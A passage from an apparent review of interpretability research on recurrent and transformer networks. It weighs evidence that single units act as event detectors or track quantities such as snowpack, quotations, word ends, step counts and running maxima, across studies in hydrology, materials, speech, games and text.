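Each message is assigned only to the unit with the highest value, even if that value is low, so a unit's list can differ from a list of the messages that activate it most. Suppose that at one login unit 167 has a value of 0.60 and another unit has 0.61. The login goes to the other unit, so unit 167's list leaves out a login to which it responded strongly. If a message about the clock leaves every unit near zero and unit 167 is highest at 0.05, unit 167's list includes that message even though the unit hardly responded to it.

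Nadeem and colleagues associate unit 167 with logging in and with Secure Shell, a protocol for remote login. Their published list for the unit has 26 messages. Eleven report logins, login attempts or accepted passwords. Six more are about other user-session events, such as a disconnection or an error from the server that checks passwords. The remaining nine are about failed file deletions, the rotation of log files, clock synchronisation and a partly sent packet. Even if the list did show what activates the unit, the unit's precision would be 42 per cent for logins and 65 per cent for user sessions in general. Its coverage is unknown because Nadeem and colleagues don't count the logins that went to other units.

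Each of the four failed file deletions has a login message within 80 seconds of it in the same list. The published table hides the routers' addresses, so there's no way to check whether both messages came from the same machine. If a router often logs a failed deletion when someone logs in, the unit may be tracking the whole period around a login rather than detecting the login itself. That would also explain how a network with no access to the words could group "accepted password" with "login information", since the two messages tend to occur together and knowing that a login is under way helps predict the next message. The network would still have learned to track this period without labels.

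Nadeem and colleagues show two other units, from a layer that must have had at least 172, judging by the numbering. The list for unit 136 has about a dozen messages from within two seconds, covering two kinds of error in reading a memory chip. The list for unit 172 is one message repeated nine times in 18 seconds. During a burst like this, the last fifteen messages become more and more alike, so a unit that is highest once will probably stay highest. Nadeem and colleagues also report that the groups became more focused when they added layers and less focused when they removed them, but they give no measurements.

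### Snow and soil water in river forecasts

The most careful work comes from hydrology, where researchers had an independent estimate of the quantity they were looking for. Hydrologists forecast a river's flow from the weather in its basin. In a cold basin, the flow in May depends on snow that fell in December, so a forecasting model must track the water held in snow and soil. Traditional models do this with explicit stores, which they update each day from the new weather and the previous day's contents. An LSTM updates its cell state in the same way, so hydrologists asked whether one of its cells might act as the snow store.

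Snow on the ground and water in the soil are lasting conditions. A cell that tracks the snowpack would therefore show events, such as snowfalls and thaws, only as rises and falls in its activation.

Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained a separate ten-unit LSTM for each of two American rivers. Each network predicted a day's flow from daily precipitation, solar radiation, temperatures and vapour pressure over the year ending that day. More than half of the precipitation in the first basin falls in freezing weather, and none does in the second. The networks accounted for 76 and 72 per cent of the variation in flow during about 13 test years. The inputs did not include the amount of snow on the ground, so a unit could track it only by combining temperature and precipitation over many days.

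An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found interpretable cells by looking at plots. Kratzert and colleagues instead compared every cell with the amount of water in the snowpack, the upper soil and the lower soil. The dataset had no measurements of these, so they took the values from an established hydrological model. They calculated each cell's correlation with each quantity over each year-long input and averaged the results. Several cells had correlations above 0.5 with both soil stores, and in the snowy basin some cells also correlated with the snowpack.

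They then studied the cell that followed the snow best, cell 4, using integrated gradients. This method estimates how much each input on each day contributed to a unit's final value. It starts from a neutral baseline input x′, moves to the real input x in m small steps, and adds up how sensitive the unit is to input i along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i)/m · Σ_{k=1…m} ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i

F is the cell's value at the end of the year. Kratzert and colleagues used 1,000 steps and a baseline of all zeros, which stands for average weather every day because they had standardised the inputs. Precipitation raised the cell's value and solar radiation lowered it, but only when the temperature was near or below freezing. The cell's value began to rise in October 1999, when the temperature fell, and dropped once even the nights stayed above freezing.

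This is better evidence than a correlation, because many things in a cold basin follow the seasons. A cell that only measured how cold the last few months had been would also correlate strongly with snow, but precipitation would not raise its value. However, Kratzert and colleagues report the analysis for only one cell in one year, and integrated gradients of this kind show what influences the cell but not how it affects the rest of the network.

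They also applied the method to the forecast itself, to see how far back the weather still mattered. During the melting season in the snowy basin, it mattered for 140 to 150 days, back to about the start of winter. In summer it mattered for only 10 to 20 days. The basin without snow also reached about 120 days in its wet season, so a long memory alone isn't a sign of snow. The network as a whole clearly uses winter weather to predict the spring flow. To find out whether it does so through cell 4, someone would have to hold that cell at its summer value all winter and check whether the spring flood disappears from the forecast.

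A correlation over a whole year is also a weak test of whether a cell detects events. Suppose snow covers the ground for 100 days of the year, and a latch switches on ten days after the first snowfall and off ten days after the thaw. The latch's correlation with the snow cover is still 0.86. A better test would compare the dates of snowfalls and thaws with the cell's day-to-day changes, but none of the hydrology studies did this.

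### Reading snow and soil from all the cells together

In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* (2022), Lees, Reece and colleagues trained one LSTM with 64 cells on 669 river basins in Great Britain. They then fitted linear probes to estimate soil moisture at four depths, or snow depth, from all 64 cell states. The target values came from ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction of land conditions. For each quantity, they used the same probe weights in every basin.

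The correlations for soil moisture look very high, but Lees and colleagues also repeated the experiment in two ways that should fail. In one, they gave the probe cell states from one basin and soil moisture from another. In the other, they shifted the data by 180 days.

| Depth of soil | Matching data | Another basin's soil | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
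| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

British basins tend to be wet and dry at the same times, so even data from the wrong basin gives a correlation of about 0.7. The informative figure is therefore the difference between the right and wrong basins. For the second layer, the probe explains about 81 per cent of the variance with matching data and 58 per cent with soil data from another basin.

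The shift in time tests whether the cells contain more than the season. If they contained only the season, a shift of half a year would turn summer into winter, and a probe trained on the shifted data could reverse its signs and do as well as before. The low scores in the top two layers suggest that the cells hold much more than the season. For the deeper layers, which dry out and refill slowly, the season seems to explain more of the result.

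A probe for snow was harder to train. When Lees and colleagues used all 669 basins, all the probe's weights went to zero, because only 33 of the basins get much snow. When they used only those 33, the median correlation was 0.84. They equate this with 84 per cent of the variance, but the share of the variance is the correlation squared, or 71 per cent. They give figures for the mismatched data only for soil moisture. Figures for snow would have been useful, because snow is the quantity for which the season alone could produce most of the correlation.

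To see where the snow signal was, they looked for the cells with the largest weights in the snow probe and plotted two of them. One, cell 48, resembles the snow record and hardly changes in summer. However, it has no score of its own, and the type of probe complicates the search. It minimises

(1/2n) Σ (c · β − y)² + αρ Σ_j |β_j| + ½α(1 − ρ) Σ_j β_j²

where c is the vector of cell states, β the weights and y the target. The first penalty favours a few nonzero weights, and the second spreads the weight over cells that carry similar signals. Lees and colleagues set ρ to 0.15, which puts most of the emphasis on the second. So cell 48 could have several near copies with smaller weights.

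Lees and colleagues don't think the signal has to be in one cell. Nothing in the training forces it to be, and the network could represent snow as the difference between two cells. They also point out that dropout, a common training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, encourages the network to store the same information in more than one place. For similar reasons, researchers studying clinical and weather models have looked for sparse features, each of which combines many units.

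Both studies compare the cells with the output of other models, which may be wrong. When Lees and colleagues used satellite estimates of soil moisture instead, the median correlation fell to 0.64. But the satellite estimates and ERA5-Land had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so it's hard to say how much of the mismatch comes from the network.

Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, avoided this problem by using a simulated river. A standard hydrological program generated 200 years of weather, snow, soil water and flow for a basin in Minnesota, so they knew exactly how much snow there was each day. They trained an LSTM with 28 units to predict the flow from the weather, then looked for the units that correlated most strongly with snow and soil water.

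Khandelwal and colleagues plot one unit for each quantity over a single year. Both units roughly follow the right pattern, but the researchers describe the agreement as "not very high". The snow unit declines much more gradually than the snowpack, so it would be difficult to date a thaw from it. They suggest that the network needed more training data, or that an ordinary LSTM isn't well suited to such quantities.

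They trained two further networks to estimate the snow and the soil water, and gave these estimates to the flow network as extra inputs. Its error on the test years fell by about 30 per cent. This also suggests that the original network had not tracked both stores accurately, since the extra inputs should otherwise have made little difference.

Lees and colleagues argue that learning the real physical relationships is the easiest way to predict hundreds of rivers, since the alternative is to learn a separate set of coincidences for each. Wang and Gupta (2026), in *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, give some reason to doubt that a network that forecasts well will contain a snow cell. They trained separate models for each of 513 American basins and varied the number of values the models could carry from day to day. On a scale where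 1 is a perfect forecast, the LSTMs' median score was 0.81 with one unit and about 0.88 with two, and changed little with more.

If two numbers are nearly enough, a network with ten or 64 cells can arrange the same information in many ways. That may be why several cells in the study by Kratzert and colleagues followed the same store. Wang and Gupta also built networks and assigned one unit to snow and another to soil in advance. After tuning these networks on river flow, they concluded that the units need not keep those roles, and that good forecasts alone don't reveal which physical stores a model contains.

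### Changes of load in a metal plate

In *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks* (2027), Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues use the terms "memory" and "event" neurons for what they see in an LSTM. The network predicts the average stress in a metal plate with a hole in it as the plate is stretched, compressed and sheared. Metal that has bent permanently responds differently afterwards, so the network has to keep track of past loading. The data come from 10,000 finite element simulations, 3,000 of them used for testing. Each simulation has 100 steps, and the load changes direction at random after every 25. The network has two layers, and its average error on the test set is 1.65 per cent.

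Guevara Garban and colleagues show all 64 units of the network's hidden state in one heatmap, averaged over the test simulations. Some units stay active throughout, which the researchers interpret as a record of the permanent deformation so far. The simulated metal can deform permanently, but it doesn't crack or suffer other damage. Other units respond briefly when the load changes direction, at steps 25, 50 and 75. The researchers don't count the units of each kind or give any scores.

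The average is hard to interpret because the load changes direction at the same steps in every simulation. Between two changes, the strain moves in a straight line from one random value to the next. After the first segment, the strain at the halfway point is the mean of two independent random values, so its typical size is about 30 per cent smaller there than at either end. A unit that followed the size of the strain without detecting changes of direction would therefore also show bands at steps 50 and 75 in the averaged heatmap. But a unit that jumps up when the load turns one way and down when it turns the other way could disappear from the average.

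A second heatmap shows a single simulation instead of an average. The simulation has eight segments, twice as long as anything in the training data, and the same kind of bands appear at the changes of direction. But a unit that merely follows the stress would also change course at those steps, because the stress does. Guevara Garban and colleagues think that the units contain a mixture of rapidly changing quantities, such as stress, and variables that track lasting changes in the metal, but they say that their results don't characterise the mixture.

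Two combinations of units account for about 88 per cent of the variation in the hidden state. The 64 units therefore mostly move together, which makes it less natural to label each one separately. The physical comparison is also loose. In the equations for the metal, the total permanent deformation can never decrease, and it stays constant while the metal behaves elastically. Most of the units had neither property.

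### Boundaries between speech sounds

Guevara Garban and colleagues averaged each unit over many simulations. In the study of speech gates, Wang and colleagues instead averaged over all the units in a layer, and this average changed abruptly at the boundaries between speech sounds. Wu and King (2016), *Investigating gated recurrent neural networks for speech synthesis*, had earlier found that the forget gates of an LSTM, averaged over 256 units, peak at the same kind of boundary. But that network turned text into speech, and its input already marked the boundaries. Wu and King themselves say the result is not surprising.

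They also found that, among 256 cells, the 120th had the highest correlation, 0.9, with one of the acoustic curves that the network had to produce. This cell tracks a continuous quantity, so it is closer to the snow cell than to an event detector.

Wang and colleagues trained small recurrent layers of 32 units on 4,620 recorded sentences and tested them on 1,680. The input contained only acoustic measurements, with no boundaries. They plot the forget gates of the first eight units for one sentence, and many of the changes in these gates line up with the boundaries. But they report scores only for the average across units, which can mark every boundary even if each unit responds to only a few. For example, some units might respond to the start of a vowel and others to the start of a silence.

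Wang and colleagues compared their gates with a standard clustering method that merges similar neighbouring stretches of sound and uses no neural network, and the best gate scored only slightly higher. On the R-value, which penalises surplus boundaries, the best gate reached 82.5 and the clustering 81.6. With noise added to the recordings, the figures were 81.2 and 80.4. So most of the boundaries are places where the sound changes sharply, and a gate that responded to any sharp change would do about as well. Showing that the gates had learned something specific to speech sounds would require testing them on abrupt changes that aren't boundaries, such as a cough or a sudden change in volume.

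### Who is holding the flag

The program that runs a video game has an exact record of every event, although a game isn't measured data in the usual sense. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained artificial players for a version of the game *Quake III Arena* in which two teams try to capture each other's flags. Each player has a recurrent network that receives only the picture on its screen and the points it scores. The trained players won more often than strong human players.

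Jaderberg and colleagues took 200 yes-or-no facts about the game from its program, such as whether the player had the flag or had recently seen a teammate. They tested whether a probe could read each fact from the network's internal state. The probe for whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases scored 91 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. In a simpler player that had trained only against itself, the score was 70 per cent.

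They also found single units that matched some of the facts. The clearest was active exactly when the player's teammate was holding the flag. For a few such units, the paper shows how the activations are distributed across game situations and how accurately the unit predicts the situation, which addresses both coverage and selectivity.

The teammate holds the flag from the time it picks the flag up until it loses or delivers it, so the unit behaves like a latch. Each player sees the game only from its own position, and the teammate is often somewhere else. Unless the screen shows who has the flag, the network must remember or infer it.

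After 45,000 training games, the probe could already read from the network whether the teammate had the flag, but the information was spread over many units. By about 200,000 games, this one unit carried it. A chance match is therefore less likely, because there were at least as many units to search at 45,000 games. The change was more pronounced in the full version of the player than in versions from which Jaderberg and colleagues had removed some components. Whether an event gets its own unit may therefore depend on the network's design and how long it has trained, even when the task is the same.

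Every game used a new, randomly generated map, with different teammates and opponents. A unit that depended on a particular wall or corridor would fail in other games, so the result also gives some evidence of invariance. Jaderberg and colleagues didn't test the unit separately on different kinds of map, and they don't report switching it off to see whether the player behaved differently.

### Which conditions the researchers tested

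In the table, "yes" means the researchers measured the condition for single units. "Partly" means they have indirect evidence, such as a correlation. "Layer" means the evidence is for an average or a combination of units. Several units follow lasting states or continuous quantities rather than events, so the table applies the four conditions to whatever each of these units is supposed to follow.

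| Study | Single units shown | Coverage | Selectivity | Invariance | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 3 of 100 | no | no | no | no |
| Nadeem and colleagues | 3 of at least 172 | no | no | no | no |
| Kratzert and colleagues | 1 of 10 in detail | partly | partly | no | no |
| Lees and colleagues | 2 of 64 | layer | layer | layer | no |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 2 of 28 | partly | partly | no | no |
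| Guevara Garban and colleagues | all 64, without scores | no | no | no | no |
| Wu and King | 1 of 256 | partly | partly | no | no |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 of 32 | layer | layer | layer | no |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | a few, total not given | yes | yes | partly | no |

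## What did networks that read text show first?

A snow cell is hard to judge without an exact record of the snow. Events in text are easier to locate, because a string of characters is a time series with one observation per step, and events such as an opening quotation mark or the end of a line fall on exact steps. A few lines of code can list every such event in a novel. Researchers can also colour each character according to a unit's activation, so that readers can check the unit by eye. These conveniences largely explain why the practice of naming single units in recurrent networks began with networks that read text.

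In 2013, Hermans and Schrauwen stacked recurrent layers in *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* so that each layer received the hidden state of the one below, because time series often carry information on several time scales. Karpathy and colleagues, who published a well-known set of named cells in 2015, call that paper the most closely related earlier work because it also examined how a network closes parentheses.

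Some events in text are much harder to track than others. A unit can detect a quotation mark from the current character alone, but it needs memory to stay on until the quotation ends. If a text has no spaces, nothing in the input marks the end of a word.

### Quotes, comments and line lengths

Karpathy and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs to predict the next character in two texts. One was Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, 3,258,246 characters of almost plain prose. The other was source code from the Linux kernel, 6,206,996 characters full of brackets, comments and indentation. It was already easy to choose weights by hand that would make an LSTM cell track quotations. The open question was whether ordinary training would find such weights, and Karpathy and colleagues knew of no earlier demonstration on real-world data. They coloured the text by tanh(c_t) and found these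 cells:

| Cell | Activation | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | on between the quotation marks | latch |
| Conditions | on inside the parentheses after "if" | latch |
| Comments and strings | on inside either one | latch |
| Line length | high after a newline, then falls with each character | counter running down, or slow integrator |
| Indentation | higher for more deeply indented code | counter |

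Coloured text isn't enough to tell whether the line-length cell loses a fixed amount or a fixed share of its value with each character. The difference matters near the end of a line, where the network must predict the newline. In *War and Peace*, where lines are about 70 characters long, a cell that counted down evenly would lose a seventh of its range over the last ten characters. A cell that lost 5 per cent of its value per character would only fall from about 5 to 3 per cent of its starting value, which is a much weaker signal.

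The indentation cell might count the blank characters at the start of the current line, or the braces still open from earlier lines. The two counts match in well-indented code, so a researcher would need badly indented code to tell which one the cell tracks.

One quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters. This is surprising because training passed gradients back only 100 steps, so an error at the closing mark couldn't directly adjust how the network had handled an opening mark 230 characters earlier. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first developed on shorter quotations and then generalised. That is plausible, since the same weights apply at every step. But the cell must hold its value very well. With a constant forget gate of 0.99, only 10 per cent of the value would remain after 230 characters. With 0.999, 79 per cent would remain. (The cell could also renew its value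 from the input along the way.)

They also measured how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several cells had a forget gate that was above 0.9 almost all the time, and they describe these cells as nearly perfect integrators. No cell had a forget gate that was almost always below 0.1, so none worked like the brief-response unit in the login example, whose forget gate stays at 0. The 0.9 threshold is lenient, because a cell whose forget gate stays at 0.9 keeps only 12 per cent of its value after 20 characters. Many of these cells might therefore be unable to hold a value through a long quotation. No output gate was almost always open or almost always closed, so later layers do not always receive what the coloured text shows.

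The named cells are examples, and Karpathy and colleagues don't say how many cells they inspected. Karpathy estimated that about 5 per cent of cells in similar networks had an interesting and readable pattern. The paper gives no hit rates or false-alarm rates, although a short script could have found every quotation in the roughly 300,000 characters of test text.

Karpathy and colleagues have better evidence for the network as a whole. They compared the LSTM with a statistical model that uses only the last 20 characters. The LSTM gave much higher probabilities to newlines in *War and Peace* and to brackets in the kernel code. For closing braces, its advantage was small when the opening brace was within 20 characters, grew until the distance reached about 60, and then slowly shrank. So the network does use information from more than 20 characters back. It is unknown whether it does so through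 the cells in the table, because they didn't switch any of them off. Later researchers did run that test on a unit for the sentiment of reviews and on units for grammatical number.

### The ends of words

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained an LSTM with 256 units on the first seven million characters of the English Wikipedia, spaces included. For each unit, they listed the five inputs that produced its largest absolute activations. About 40 units looked meaningful to them, and they describe three of these.

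One unit is called the punctuation unit because it peaks at closing punctuation marks. But in all five of its examples the mark comes right after a year, as in "in 1921.", so a unit that detects the ends of dates would produce the same examples. A second unit peaks after strings such as "concentra" and "introdu", before the network has read the ending "-tion", so it anticipates the ending rather than detecting it.

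The third, the word unit, responds briefly at the ends of words and of word-like parts, such as "according" in "accordingly". Kementchedjhieva and Lopez give two reasons to reject the explanation that it merely predicts the next space, which would produce a similar response. The unit doesn't peak at closing brackets, even though a space usually follows them, and its correlation with the predicted probability of a space is only 0.08 over the whole training set.

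The second reason also counts against their own explanation. Suppose one character in six ends a word, and a unit fires at 90 per cent of word ends and 10 per cent of other characters. If the network gives spaces a high probability at word ends and a low one elsewhere, the unit's correlation with that probability should be about 0.7. A correlation of 0.08 is therefore hard to reconcile with a reliable detector of word ends. One possible explanation is that the unit marks some word ends with positive values and others with negative ones, which a ranking by absolute value would hide.

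Kementchedjhieva and Lopez then trained a second network to find the boundaries between morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, from the first network's hidden state. Its F1 was 53.3 per cent. It did much better at boundaries where a word could have ended, as in "drink+ing" (68.9 per cent), than where one couldn't, as in "intens+ify" (27.6 per cent). The language model seems to have learned about morphemes mainly by generalising from words. These scores don't measure the word unit alone, because the second network read all 256 units. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez say they were lucky to find such an interpretable unit and call for tests of how reliably it appears.

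Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, ran part of that test. They trained networks on the English, German and Italian Wikipedias with all the spaces removed, so a unit could not detect word ends merely by predicting spaces. They then correlated every unit with a label for the last letter of a word, using 10,000 positions, half of them word ends. The best LSTM units reached correlations of 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. Hahn and Baroni initially accepted only correlations of at least 0.70, so they missed these units until a reviewer encouraged them to look further.

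They scored the best unit by setting one threshold on its activation and counting every position above (or below) it as a word end. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the whole layer. The first test used running text. The second used equal numbers of word ends and other positions, so chance was 50 per cent, and it excluded any word that had appeared in the classifier's training data.

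| LSTM | One unit, running text (F1) | Whole layer, running text (F1) | One unit, new words (accuracy) | Whole layer, new words (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.7 | 93.0 | 77.5 | 90.0 |
| German | 86.6 | 91.9 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| Italian | 85.6 | 92.2 | 75.5 | 82.9 |

On running text, one unit comes close to the whole layer. The second test is less flattering. If a fifth of the letters in running text end a word, and the English unit made errors at the rate it did in the second test, its F1 would be about 58 per cent instead of 88. Probably the unit does best on very common words, many of which the second test leaves out. (The German probe's slightly lower score than the single unit's doesn't mean that the layer holds less information. The probe had to set about a thousand weights from 1,000 examples.)

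In simple recurrent networks, the best units had correlations of only 0.40 to 0.46. Their F1 on running text was 66 to 71 per cent, while probes on the whole layer reached 85 per cent or more. These networks held much of the same information but spread it over more units.

Among the 30 sequences that the German unit most often failed to divide, 24 were frequent combinations such as "bis zu" ("up to"), and three were city names such as "Los Angeles". The unit also divided words too early, after prefixes, parts of compounds, and strings that happened to match a word, such as "sie" ("she") in "sieben" ("seven"). Hahn and Baroni conclude that the unit tracks salient linguistic boundaries at several levels, which often coincide with the ends of words.

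This description accounts for most of the errors, but it is harder to test than the original one because nobody has a list of salient boundaries made without looking at the unit, while a script can list the ends of words. A simpler possibility is that the unit follows the network's uncertainty about the next letter. In a 1990 experiment that Hahn and Baroni cite as a forerunner, Elman trained a small network on words run together without spaces, and its prediction errors fell within each word and jumped at the start of the next. A unit that followed uncertainty would peak at the ends of words and prefixes and stay low in the middle of "Los Angeles". Comparing the unit's activity with the spread of the network's predictions would help decide between the two explanations, but Hahn and Baroni report no such comparison.

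### Counting the steps

In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) set a task in which the event depends only on position. An LSTM reads a sequence of fixed length and must then name the middle word. Networks trained on random words failed at lengths above ten. A 100-unit network trained on English text learned to do the task perfectly at 300 words, even when the test sequences were random strings of rare words.

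One way to solve the task is to count up to the middle, store the word there, and ignore everything after it. Liu and colleagues looked for counters by using linear regression to predict the number of words read so far. R², the share of the variation that the prediction explains, was 0.919 for unit 77, 0.901 for unit 61 and 0.998 for all the cell states together. In the one test sequence they plot, both units rise steadily until the middle word and then drop to nearly zero, so each is a counter that resets, and the sudden drop marks the event.

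An R² of 0.919 means a typical error of about 12 steps, and 0.901 means about 14, while the 0.998 for the whole cell state means about 2. These errors assume that the published figures cover only the 151 steps up to the middle word. They presumably do, because a unit that rose evenly to the middle and then stayed at zero would have an R² of only about 0.2 over the full 300 steps. An error of 12 steps would make the network store the wrong word, yet this network outputs the right one every time.

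So the network can't be relying on a straight-line reading of unit 77 alone. It may be combining several imprecise counters. But R² is also below 1 for a unit that counts exactly along a curve. A unit whose value was the square of the step number would identify every step without error, yet its R² would be only 0.94. A regression on 100 units can correct for such a curve by combining units with different curves. A researcher could find out how much of the gap is noise and how much is curvature by fitting a curve to each unit, or by plotting its value at the same step in many sequences.

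Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether an LSTM could learn the task at all, so they trained the network three times and analysed the version with the best validation accuracy. The result doesn't show how often training produces such counters.

Weiss and colleagues found cleaner counters in ten-unit LSTMs trained to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. One cell's value rose with each a and fell with each b. Training used up to 100 of each letter, and the LSTM still judged strings correctly at 256 of each, while a GRU began to accept strings with one b too many after 38. The LSTM's count drifts because its gates never fully close or open. In an example from Weiss and colleagues, a cell that rose by 0.99 and fell by 0.98 would be off by one letter after 100 of each.

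### What became of the line-length cell

Most language models are now transformers, which access earlier text directly instead of carrying a hidden state from step to step. They too must predict where lines end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

A linear probe predicted the number of characters since the last newline with an R² of 0.985, but the model uses more than one direction to store the count. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal state for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variation. Ten learned features cover the curve, each active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension isn't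 expressive enough because the model has to keep many counts distinguishable.

They also tested whether the model used the count. Removing the directions that hold it seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next item was a newline, and replacing the count with a different one changed whether the model broke the line. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), removing three such directions sharply increased line-breaking errors at every width tested. Karpathy and colleagues ran no comparable test on their line-length cell, so that cell may have been the most readable part of a count it shared with other cells.

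## How do a unit's weights make it an event detector?

The weights determine a unit's response to every possible input, while a recording shows only its responses to the inputs someone chose. In a small enough network, a researcher can therefore use the weights to prove what a unit detects. The best example is in *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety.

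The network reads ten numbers, one per step, and then has to give the position of the second-largest. It is a simple recurrent network with 16 units and no shift b. Its function g is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It has 432 weights: 16 from the input to the units, 256 between the units and 160 from the units to ten output scores. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. On numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the answer is right 95.3 per cent of the time.

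### Two units that track the maximum

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's answers unchanged. ARC used this freedom to rescale the units. The strong weights into units 2 and 4 were then all close to 1 or −1, and the rest were close to zero. Writing h2 and h4 for the two units and x for the input, that gives approximately

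```
h2(t) = ReLU( h2(t−1) + h4(t−1) )
h4(t) = ReLU( x(t) − h2(t−1) − h4(t−1) )
```

Let M(t) be the largest of zero and the first t numbers, so M(0) = 0. After step t, unit 2 holds the previous maximum, M(t−1), and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it, M(t) − M(t−1).

The proof that units 2 and 4 always add up to M(t) is by induction. Before the first step, both units and M(0) are zero. Now suppose that the units add up to M(t−1) after step t−1. Unit 2 then becomes ReLU(M(t−1)), which equals M(t−1) because M is never negative. Unit 4 becomes ReLU(x(t) − M(t−1)). If x(t) is larger than the old maximum, this is the difference between them. Otherwise, unit 4 is zero and the maximum doesn't change. In both cases unit 4 equals M(t) − M(t−1), so the two units add up to M(t).

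Unit 4 is therefore above zero exactly when the latest number is a new maximum and is itself above zero. For the inputs 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 1.5, the two units take these values:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Unit 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

Because of the condition "above zero", even a unit that followed the equations exactly would miss some new maxima. If the first number counts as a maximum, ten random numbers contain 2.93 new maxima on average, and 0.69 of these are below zero. The unit would therefore miss 24 per cent of new maxima, or 10 per cent if the first number doesn't count. This does the network little harm, because the second-largest of ten numbers is below zero in only about 1 per cent of sequences.

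Unit 4 is perfectly selective in the idealised equations. Its invariance is more complicated, because its value depends on how far the new number exceeds the old maximum. Unit 2's memory update uses that exact amount, so a variable that only indicated whether there was a new maximum would not be enough, though it would be easier to name.

The trained weights only approximate these equations. If both weights into unit 2 were 0.99 instead of 1, the stored maximum would shrink by 1 per cent per step, and a maximum of 1.5 would fall to about 1.38 after eight steps. An input of 1.45 would then set off unit 4, although it isn't a new maximum.

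### Maxima with one number left out

ARC found three more units that depend almost entirely on the input and on units with known roles:

```
h6(t) = ReLU( h2(t−1) − x(t) )
h7(t) = ReLU( h2(t−1) + h4(t−1) − x(t) )
h1(t) = ReLU( h2(t−1) + h4(t−1) + h6(t−1) − h7(t−1) − x(t) )
```

Unit 7 is the reverse of unit 4. It is above zero when the latest number is less than the old maximum, and its value is the difference between them.

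Unit 6 makes the same comparison with an older maximum. At step t−1, unit 2 holds M(t−2), which doesn't include the number from step t−1. Adding x(t) back to unit 6 therefore gives the largest of all the numbers so far except the previous one (or zero, if they are all negative).

The only earlier number that unit 1 leaves out is x(t−2). Units 2 and 4 contribute M(t−1). The difference between units 6 and 7 is the larger of M(t−3) and x(t−1), minus M(t−1). The two M(t−1) terms cancel, so the total is the larger of M(t−3) and x(t−1), minus the new number x(t).

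Adding a fifth input, 0.4, to the example shows the purpose of these units. Unit 7 becomes 1.1, so the maximum is 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5. Unit 6 becomes 0.8, so the maximum without the fourth number is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Leaving out the fourth number lowers the maximum, so the fourth number is the largest and 1.2 is the second-largest. Unit 1, which leaves out the third number, is also 1.1 because the third number isn't the largest.

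ARC extended this pattern by hand to build a 22-unit network that computes all ten maxima, with each number left out in turn, and is right 99 per cent of the time. Those ten values alone wouldn't be enough. They determine the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest, but the sequences 3, 2, 1 and 3, 1, 2 produce the same maxima and have different answers. So the state must also contain some information about when the second-largest number arrived.

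### What the weights have not explained

The five units are easier to analyze than the rest of the network. Most of the other 11 have strong connections to many units, so nobody can split them into small groups and solve each group in turn. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained units to units in the 22-unit network, and it didn't track the errors from rounding the weights to 1, −1 and 0.

ARC has a demanding standard for an explanation. It should yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from the weights, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. A network with two units and two inputs shows what success looks like. An idealised version, which is always right, has the units

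```
h1 = ReLU( x(2) − x(1) )        h2 = ReLU( x(1) − x(2) )
```

after the second step. The first is a detector for "the second number is larger", and the outputs simply compare the two units. In the trained version the weights are slightly off, and the two numbers count almost but not exactly equally. From the size of this mismatch, ARC calculated that the network should make one error in about 13,000 sequences, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of sequences to find that out.

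This calculation went through every combination of on and off units. The larger network has 16 units and ten steps, so it has up to 2^160 combinations. A network with four units and three inputs was already too large for plain enumeration, but ARC could use approximate symmetries in its weights to roughly match the efficiency of sampling.

For the 16-unit network, sampling is hard to beat. Running it on 1,000 random sequences takes about 2.9 million multiplications and gives the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC has posed the open challenge of finding a method that uses the weights and does as well for the same amount of computing. (One good estimate could be luck, so the method has to work on average over copies of the network with noise added to the weights.)

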